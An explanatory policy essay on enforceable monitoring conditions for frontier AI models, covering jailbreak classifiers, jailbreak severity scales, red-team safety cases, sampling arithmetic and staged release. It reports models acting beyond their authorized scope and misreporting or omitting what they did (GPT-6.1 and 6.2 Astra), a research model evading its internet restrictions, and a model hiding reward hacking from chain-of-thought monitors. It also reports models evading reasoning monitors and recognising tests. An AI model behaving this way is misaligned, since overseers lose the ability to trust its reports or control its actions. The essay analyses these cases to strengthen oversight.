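A 99% block rate protects less than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says even a successful attempt would give the attacker little of use. A hundred blocked requests from one account are also easy to notice, so the classifier works best if someone watches for repeated attempts and closes accounts.

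Researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The tests were an outside check, but this description covers both versions, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier added. Success rates for the same attacks before and after the change would have been more informative.

Mythos 5 came back first. Wingrove and Metz report that in a letter dated June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could release the model to "certain trusted partners". The letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. Bove counts over 100 approved organizations, all of them US companies and federal agencies. Earlier in June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Anthropic's program for cyber defenders.

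The government therefore cleared Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This order was reasonable because risk also depends on who is using a model, and Anthropic could limit Mythos 5 to a short list of approved defenders. The order also means that Mythos 5's clearance probably had little to do with Fable 5's new classifier.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick announced on June 30 that Anthropic no longer needed an export license. In exchange, according to The Next Web, the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

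Anthropic published a more detailed list of four commitments on the same day:

- Before broadly releasing any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share its new safeguards so that they can test them. It will also give the government its threat reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse established under the June executive order.
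- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also announced that it was drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It opened a program for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock.

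Anthropic describes the four commitments as a combination of work it was already doing and new proposals, so they require less new work than their length suggests. Most of them concern future models. The promise to respond quickly to new jailbreaks could make Fable 5 itself safer, but only after someone finds one. In promising early access, Anthropic did not specify what happens if the government's tests go badly.

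When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use only half of their weekly usage limits on it until July 7. This restriction looks more like a pricing decision than a safety measure, because Anthropic offered the model worldwide from the first day and required subscribers to use usage credits for it after July 7. The Next Web, however, cites the restriction in describing the return as deliberately gradual.

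### Lower risk or a condition for permission

Whether the redesign made anyone safer depends partly on who was right about the jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model. In that case, the classifier prevented almost no harm and inconvenienced programmers, and its main effect was to satisfy the government.

If the government was right, the jailbreak could have led an attacker to much more dangerous abilities. Blocking the technique would then help against anyone who already knew it, such as the China-linked group in the unconfirmed reports. But it would do less against techniques that nobody has reported, and Anthropic expects people to find more. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

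Without a published criterion, outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic ended the dispute by passing a test or by reaching a deal. US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. But after the government had cleared Mythos 5, Wingrove and Metz wrote that it was unclear what steps Anthropic had needed to take. Several outlets attributed the later reversal on Fable 5 to criticism from the industry and fear of foreign competition, though The Next Web points out that this is analysis, not an official explanation.

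Four kinds of evidence would help answer the question:

- **Attack results.** Testers would run the same attacks on the old and new safeguards, including variants that Anthropic did not use in training. If the new classifier cut the success rate of the reported technique from 20% to 0.5%, but that of the variants only from 20% to 18%, Anthropic would have fixed little beyond the example.
- **Added ability.** Skilled attackers would try to do the same work with a jailbroken Fable 5 and with the best alternatives. The difference between their results is the harm that a better safeguard could prevent.
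- **False alarms.** Anthropic would publish the share of harmless coding requests it blocked before and after the change.
- **The decision rule.** The government would show what result it had required, and that it had set the requirement before seeing the tests.

Anthropic blocked one technique and met the government's conditions. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that the risk from Fable 5 probably fell a little. Showing a large reduction would require results against techniques other than the one in the report.

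### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after its own researchers objected. In June, by contrast, it had limited GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Because Astra had not launched, no public users lost access to it.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users about its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

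In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or used external tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also misreported what it had and had not done. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that the model deceived users more often than the previous version.

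The model did write better and show less "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and respect for limits. For example, a model asked to repair a program may find that it lacks access to a database it needs. A lazy model stops there, while a persistent one may look for another way in. The user wants that persistence only up to the point where the model should have asked.

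OpenAI was right to fix these faults before release. Users rely on a model's own account of its work, so a false account can hide the fault from the person best placed to report it. Customers monitoring the model would therefore detect the fault slowly, after they had already acted on the false information.

InfoCity reports that OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1's base through further rounds of reinforcement learning, use it for new GPT-6 models, and study the causes more deeply. This is harder than adding a classifier, because OpenAI had to change what the model tends to do across many tasks without making it lazy again.

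OpenAI was also changing how it trained its models, partly because of incidents that did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI held back some large reinforcement-learning runs until it had set higher safety and security requirements for them. It restarted one such run on August 28. On September 20, an internal research model got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed it after cutting off their internet access.

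### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, seven weeks after announcing that it would not release GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release a new model that month, which makes the test results more important.

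OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes better documents, cleaner code and lower prices, while the system card contains the safety results. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra's behavior and improved the isolation of its research environments before widening the model's internal use in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

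Retesting exposed a new fault in both GPT-6.2 models, which in early tests resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, the September model OpenAI had already released. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. The company acknowledges that its stricter limits restrict some legitimate security research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

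The increase in hacking ability makes this drawback easier to justify. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Defenders who want fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra need separate approval, which OpenAI gave to only a small group at launch.

The results are less reassuring about the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the models.

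Failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than falsely claiming to have done something, but it is still a fault in how the model reports its work, one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had failed. OpenAI apparently judged that the fault was now small enough to study after release. An outsider would need the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests to check that judgment. The highlights of the system card instead compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra. That comparison shows whether customers got a safer model than before, but not how much of GPT-6.1's problem OpenAI had repaired.

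Retests like these are also becoming harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, since recognizing a test does not prove that the model changed its behavior. But a developer that has just retrained a model to respect limits should check it on tasks that look like real work.

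### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers also watch for misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. A badly chosen design change can teach a model to leave such intentions out of its written reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a reward without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a model might alter a test so that its faulty program passes. Google penalized such shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could reduce it by no longer writing about shortcuts,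 even if it still took them.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The table sets the first two measures to 100 at the start of training.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | 100 | 126 |
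| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased, while open discussion of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A perfect reader of the reasoning could have caught 89% of the shortcuts at first but only 64% later.

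Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first run. It does not show that the penalty caused the 26% increase in signs of shortcuts, because a model may get better at finding shortcuts as it trains. The first run was also small and not part of any model that Google released, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

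Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can instead inspect the solution and penalize the shortcut there. This takes more work, because the developer has to find the shortcut without relying on the reasoning, but the reasoning then remains useful for finding shortcuts that the inspection misses.

The accident matters for the order of steps because a developer may plan to fix one fault before release and monitor for another afterwards. If the fix changes what the model writes down, the monitor may work less well by release. The developer should therefore retest the monitor along with the model, for example by running tasks with a shortcut the testers already know about and counting how often the monitor reports it. OpenAI says it evaluates how well monitors can detect misconduct both during training and before deployment.

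Such tests do not always exist when a model is released. Cheng points out that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before the existence of the benchmark that revealed the model's unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often get past monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to do so, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

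OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects monitors that read only the reasoning to lose most of their value soon, but thinks monitors that also see the model's actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. A developer that replaces GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra cannot assume that the old monitor will catch as much as before.

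## Writing monitoring conditions that can be enforced

If an approval depends on monitoring, the condition has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer has met it. A developer can meet a condition that only requires "monitoring" by keeping an old monitor running on a new model, even if the monitor catches much less than it did before.

### From a promise to a condition

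Suppose a developer runs a model on its own servers and handles 10 million sessions a day (an invented figure). A classifier blocks requests for exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. A regulator approves the release on the condition that the developer "will monitor for cyber misuse and take appropriate action".

The developer could hardly break this condition, because having an employee look at a chart once a month would count as monitoring, and the company itself decides what is appropriate. The table shows a corrected version.

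| Part | Repaired condition |
|---|---|
| Signal | A session in which the model writes a working exploit for a flaw that has no patch yet |
| Threshold | One confirmed session, whether it comes from the developer's checks or from an outside report |
| Time to detect | The developer checks 500,000 randomly chosen sessions a week, spread over every day, and staff confirm or reject each alarm within 24 hours |
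| Time to respond | The developer blocks the technique within 72 hours of confirmation |
| Owner | The head of safeguards or a named deputy, either of whom can switch off the coding feature without asking anyone |
| Access to data | The developer keeps the sampled sessions for 12 months, and an outside auditor may draw a separate sample |
| Outside report | The developer tells the regulator about each confirmed session within 24 hours and sends a monthly count, even if the count is zero |
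| Consequence | If the developer misses the 72-hour limit, the coding feature goes off until an outside tester has confirmed the fix |
| End date | The approval lapses after six months unless the regulator renews it |

The developer has to report a count of zero because a missing report could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody looked. The consequence takes effect without a hearing because a developer could otherwise argue for weeks while the exploits continued. The end date applies to the whole approval because, if only the duty to monitor expired, the developer would still be allowed to run the model without monitoring it.

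The signal is the hardest part to write because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should block. The list includes ransomware and data theft. It also includes exploit writing and penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic has better ways to limit such work to people it trusts. Whether the classifiers should block a search for vulnerabilities depends on whether other widely available models could easily find the same flaw.

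A monitoring condition is easier to enforce if an auditor can check it from the log alone. An auditor can recognize ransomware in a log, for example. But to judge whether a vulnerability was hard to find, the auditor would have to give the same task to several other models, and the answer could change when new models are released the next month.

The auditor also needs the developer to keep the log. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 include reviewing past use for patterns of misuse, which works only on records the company still has. If a developer deletes everything after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in the sixth month can check only the last 30 days. But stored conversations can contain medical questions or trade secrets that a thief could steal. Keeping only the sampled and flagged sessions, as in the repaired condition, reduces that risk and still gives the auditor something to examine.

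### What a clean sample proves

Random checks are informative even when they find nothing. If something occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, checking about 3/*p* randomly chosen sessions gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So if no cases are found in *n* randomly chosen sessions, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

With 30,000 clean sessions, the bound is 1 in 10,000. At 10 million sessions a day, that allows up to 1,000 exploits daily. To lower the bound to one exploit a day, the developer would have to check 30 million sessions, or three days of traffic, without finding an exploit.

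This assumes that the reviewer recognizes every exploit. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*s* × *n*).

| Share of exploits caught | Bound after 30,000 clean sessions | Exploits a day the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 6,000 | 1,667 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |

The developer can estimate *s* by planting sessions that contain known exploits. If the reviewer catches 30 of 50, the best estimate is 60%, but the true share could be from about 45% to 74%. A cautious regulator would use the lower figure, which allows about 2,200 exploits a day. Even 45% may be too high, because real attackers disguise their work in ways the staff who wrote the planted sessions may not have thought of.

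The sample of 500,000 sessions in the repaired condition comes from the same arithmetic. Suppose the regulator wants a 95% chance of noticing, within a week, a jailbreak that produces 100 exploits a day, or 1 in 100,000 sessions. A perfect reviewer would need to see 300,000 sessions. A reviewer that catches 60% of exploits would need to see 500,000, about 0.7% of the week's traffic. With that sample, a jailbreak that produces only ten exploits a day has a 26% chance of being noticed in any one week, and reaching 95% would take ten weeks.

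Staff can't read 500,000 sessions a week, so an AI system would read them first and staff would check its alarms. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions, staff would get about 500 false alarms a week, which a small team could handle. Running the same system on all traffic would catch far more exploits, but it would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. If there were 100 real exploits a day and the system caught 60, only about 1 alarm in 170 would be real. A condition that requires the developer to screen all traffic should therefore specify how many alarms staff must check.

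A sample describes only the period it comes from. A clean sample from last week gives no protection against a jailbreak posted tonight, so the developer also needs to know how hard its safeguards are to break.

### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn that difficulty into an estimate of harm. The paper's hypothetical developer has a model that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to keep the expected harm that the model adds below a fixed threshold.

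Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps someone would take to cause the harm. Members of a red team then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member has gotten the model to answer after a given time. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

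The developer doesn't ban the testers' accounts during this exercise, because bans would leave the testers less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The combined results give a curve of how much time a novice would need to get a given number of answers.

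The developer then has to estimate how many people would spend that long. The expected harm in a year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the harm from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates the harm with the model on the market and subtracts the harm that would happen without it.

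Safeguards change the result through p(t). If a novice makes *Q* requests a day and needs E(r) days to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later, and some people will have given up by then.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 novices a year make a serious attempt. Each needs 100 answers and gets five a day from an unprotected model. A novice who gets all 100 has a 10% chance of success, and one who gets fewer has none. Without the model there would be 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years. The developer's limit is 0.2 additional successes a year.

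| Situation | Days spent evading safeguards | Total days needed | Novices who persist that long | Successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 20 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Safeguards at release | 80 | 100 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| After a new jailbreak | 10 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.56 |

The safeguards lower the risk because few people would keep trying for 100 days, though every answer is still possible to get. The risk estimate depends on that assumption as much as on the red team's results. If 15% of novices persisted instead of 5%, the model would add 0.26 successes a year and exceed the limit. A red team cannot measure how many would-be attackers would keep trying, so the developer has to rely on experts' judgment.

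### Updating the estimate after release

The red team in this safety case keeps working after release, and its work can include a bug bounty. Its members look for new jailbreaks online and may buy them on black markets, as a novice could. When they find a faster way past the safeguards, the developer recalculates the risk. In the example, a jailbreak that cuts the time spent evading the safeguards from 80 days to 10 raises the risk estimate from 0.06 to 0.56.

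A developer has to start repairs before its risk estimate exceeds the limit. Clymer and colleagues give the developer a month to respond, so it has to compare the limit with a forecast one month ahead, assuming the safeguards suddenly stop working. Harm lags behind a jailbreak because a novice still needs weeks or months to use the model's answers. In a simulation with illustrative values, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within a month would have had time to spare. If it could not repair the safeguards, it would restrict access.

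The month is an arbitrary choice, and it would be much too long for an attack that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats to future work and say that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. These limits exclude some of the hacking that worries governments most.

The developer's own written policy is also almost the only evidence that it will respond within a month. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers run practice drills before release. A regulator could require an unannounced drill and time the repair.

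The red-team effort needed to jailbreak a model varies widely between models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 1,500 attacks by FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, against each of four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area, such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,200.

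A regulator could use such a figure as a signal by requiring the same test every month and a response if the cost falls below a set amount. But FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly documented techniques, and skilled attackers can do better. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The accuracy of the effort estimate therefore depends on the red team's skill and motivation. Clymer and colleagues require testers who are more competent on average than the novices, earn large sums for success, and own no shares in the company.

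### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for keeping a whole safety case up to date. In most industries, companies revise safety cases by hand, slowly and infrequently. The paper proposed partly automating this work with software that links the claims in a safety case to measurements called safety performance indicators. It took the indicators from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, and demonstrated the approach on a safety case for offensive cyber abilities.

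For example, a safety case might include the claim that an expert needs at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If someone reports one that took six hours, the software marks that claim as doubtful, along with every conclusion that depends on it. People still have to decide whether to repair the argument or restrict the model. Cârlan and colleagues caution that the initial argument has to be sound, especially for severe risks, because updates cannot make up for an unsound one.

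Five months later, the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues gave a number that such a system could track and a deadline for acting on it. Companies have adopted the idea more loosely. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both provide for updates after release, but OpenAI decides for itself whether its reasoning has failed. In an enforceable version, a measurement outside the agreed range would automatically reopen the safety case.

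### Incident reports and bounties

Governments have written incident reporting into their rules more often than any other monitoring condition. Unlike the laws of California and New York, the EU's Code of Practice sets the deadline by the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. It then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

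These duties have a clear deadline and an outside recipient, but they generally apply too late to prevent the first harm. Most of California's triggers require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers would probably not have to report a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone. Anthropic promised in June to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, which covers this gap for one company, but it set no fixed deadline.

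The reporting deadline usually runs from when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that monitors badly learns of fewer incidents to report, so a duty to report should come with a duty to look for incidents. The repaired condition requires a sample for this reason.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to help find jailbreaks. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets answers to a set of harmful biology questions. That maximum is more than the entire budget of a novice, as Clymer and colleagues define one, but a criminal group could outbid it, and the finder could also sell the same jailbreak to several buyers. Anthropic shares the questions only with people it has accepted into the program and sets each reward at its own discretion.

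AI Frontiers argues that developers must give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find. A regulator could turn this into a condition by requiring the developer to acknowledge each report within a day and to publish how long it took to fix each confirmed jailbreak.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Deadlines like these should depend on how serious the jailbreak is, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed that nobody had an agreed way to measure that. Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026, written with industry partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from the sum of four scores:

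- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** measures how many kinds of target or attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill the attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level. The developer may raise the level, for example if a fix will take a long time, but may not lower it.

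One of Anthropic's examples is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks. It gets the full score for discoverability because anyone can find it, and a high score for breadth because it works for so many tasks. If the model then gives expert-level help after a single try, the other two scores are also high. Anthropic rates this example CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). A database attack that any tutorial explains is CJS-0.

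The score also depends on the date. Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in logging software that much of the internet relied on, became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, the jailbreak's capability gain was close to zero, and it would rank at or near the bottom of Anthropic's scale. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable, but Anthropic had just used that comparison to defend itself, which is a good reason to have someone else do the scoring.

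CNAS proposed a way to do this a few days before the controls ended. CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a permanent process in which they collect reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on other developers' models before judging the severity. CNAS's four criteria mostly overlap with Anthropic's, but one of them, "depth", covers whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for a long task in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for this, although an attacker can do much more with a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task.

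Anthropic's scale is also only weakly tied to any required response. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity", but it sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A useful condition would require action earlier, for instance within 24 hours of any report of a jailbreak that appears to rate CJS-3 or above, even if the score is unconfirmed.

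The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped found, released a successor in November 2026, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's proposal. It also uses four scores, each from zero to three. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The framework is not final, and the Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

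A monitoring condition should require the developer to rescore open jailbreaks at regular intervals, because the scores can change even when the model does not. Suppose researchers spend heavily on computing to find a jailbreak that makes a model write one particular exploit as well as it could without safeguards, but only with expert guidance. On the Forum's scale, it would get a three for capability gain and zeros for the rest. A month later, someone posts a version online that a beginner can use with little effort, and the two likelihood scores rise from zero to three.

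Scores can also fall even if no one has fixed the jailbreak. Both scales compare a jailbreak with the available alternatives, and Tom's Hardware includes models with fewer safeguards among them. As long as an attacker can break a rival model for $58, a jailbreak of a better-protected model that gives the same help scores low. A regulator can prevent this by always comparing against the alternatives that were available on the date of approval. It can also add a trigger that doesn't depend on alternatives, such as any confirmed use of the model in an attack on a hospital.

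### The record of accelerated drug approval

Even a well-written condition may fail if the developer loses interest in it once the model is on the market. American drug regulators have faced this problem since 1992, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. The FDA can grant it on early evidence, such as shrinking tumors, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. In return, the company must complete a confirmatory trial after approval.

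Companies have often been late with confirmatory trials. The inspector general of the US health department reported in September 2022 that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and that 104 of them still had incomplete confirmatory trials. In 35 of those 104 cases (34%), at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and a few were more than five years late. The late cases are 13% of all 278 approvals, but that figure leaves out companies that eventually finished late trials.

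A finished trial does not always show whether a drug helps patients. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still unresolved. Only 43% had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial, so the FDA had granted some regular approvals on weaker evidence than patients might expect.

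Withdrawal can also be slow when a company resists. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a large trial meant to confirm its benefit found that the drug did not work. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and the drug remained available until the agency withdrew approval in April 2023, about four years after the trial result.

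Congress responded to such delays in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on their progress about every six months, and they break the law if they fail to pursue the trial diligently. The act also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency said that "under way" generally means the trial has a target completion date, has begun enrolling patients, and is progressing well enough to finish on time.

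The FDA used the new power in March 2024, when it declined to approve odronextamab, Regeneron's lymphoma drug, for two uses. According to Regeneron, the only obstacle was how far enrollment had progressed in the confirmatory trials. Under the old rules, the FDA could have approved the drug and followed up on the trials over the next few years.

The same approach would work for AI. A regulator has the most influence before approval, when the developer is eager to launch, so it should require monitoring to be under way before it approves the model. The developer in the earlier example could run its sampling system on employees' sessions, find exploits that an auditor has planted, and complete a timed repair. It could also give the auditor access to the records before launch. None of this requires public use, so the developer has no good reason to delay it until after launch.

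The faster withdrawal procedure is also worth copying, because a slow one favors companies whose products are already on the market. An AI developer can shut off a hosted model within minutes, whereas a withdrawn drug may still be in patients' homes.

Delays matter much more for AI. The late drug trials overran by months or years, but a frontier model may have a successor within five months. A condition that its developer met a year late would probably have no effect. Monitoring produces results in days, so an AI regulator can set deadlines that would be impossible for a trial that has to track whether patients survive.

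Monitoring a model also differs from running a confirmatory trial, which compares patients who take a drug with patients who don't while the drug stays the same. An AI developer keeps changing both the model and its safeguards, and attackers change their methods in response to the safeguards. A good result in March may be weak evidence about June, so the developer can never finish monitoring the way a drug company finishes a trial.

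The largest difference is that no American agency has the kind of power over frontier models that the FDA has over drugs. An AI developer's monitoring conditions therefore mostly come from its own policy, a contract or a settlement with the government. Whoever negotiates them has to write the consequence for breaking them into the agreement, since the law may not supply one.

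## Staged release and changes made after approval

A developer has a reason to meet its monitoring conditions as long as it wants something from whoever set them. A staged release uses this incentive by replacing one approval with several smaller ones, each for a wider group of users than the last. If the developer neglects its monitoring at one stage, the approver can refuse the next. But developers also change their models between stages and after the last one, so the model in use may differ from the one that was approved.

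### Five stages and their entry conditions

A model can go through up to five stages, though most closed models stop at general access.

| Stage | Evidence that should allow it | Findings that should send the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Tests of dangerous abilities, attempts to make the model steal data or its own weights, and proof that isolation and monitoring work | The model gets around its restrictions, or the monitors miss planted misconduct |
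| Trusted partners | Several weeks of monitored use by staff, an explanation for every serious incident, and a check of each partner's security | The model damages a partner's systems, or outsiders get in through a partner |
| Limited preview | Finished safeguards that outside testers have attacked | A jailbreak that gives an attacker serious help |
| General access | Results from preview users who resemble the public, and a timed repair of a reported jailbreak | A universal jailbreak, or confirmed use in a serious attack |
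| Open weights | Tests with every safeguard removed and after further training by a hostile expert | None, because nobody can recall the weights |

Even the first stage, internal use, can harm outsiders. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The evidence for approving internal use therefore has to cover the test machines and their network connections as well as the model.

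A developer can return a model to a smaller group of users or to training. OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before general access and sent the model back to training. A retrained model should go through the earlier stages again, because results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

A small first stage limits harm because fewer people use the model while the developer repairs a fault. In an invented example, a model does serious damage in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, someone notices the first case at once, and the model stays on during a five-day repair. In a preview with 10,000 sessions a day, on average the first case comes after ten days and the repair period adds half a case. With a million sessions a day, the first case comes within a few hours, but the repair period adds 50 cases. Finding the fault takes the same number of sessions on average in both cases.

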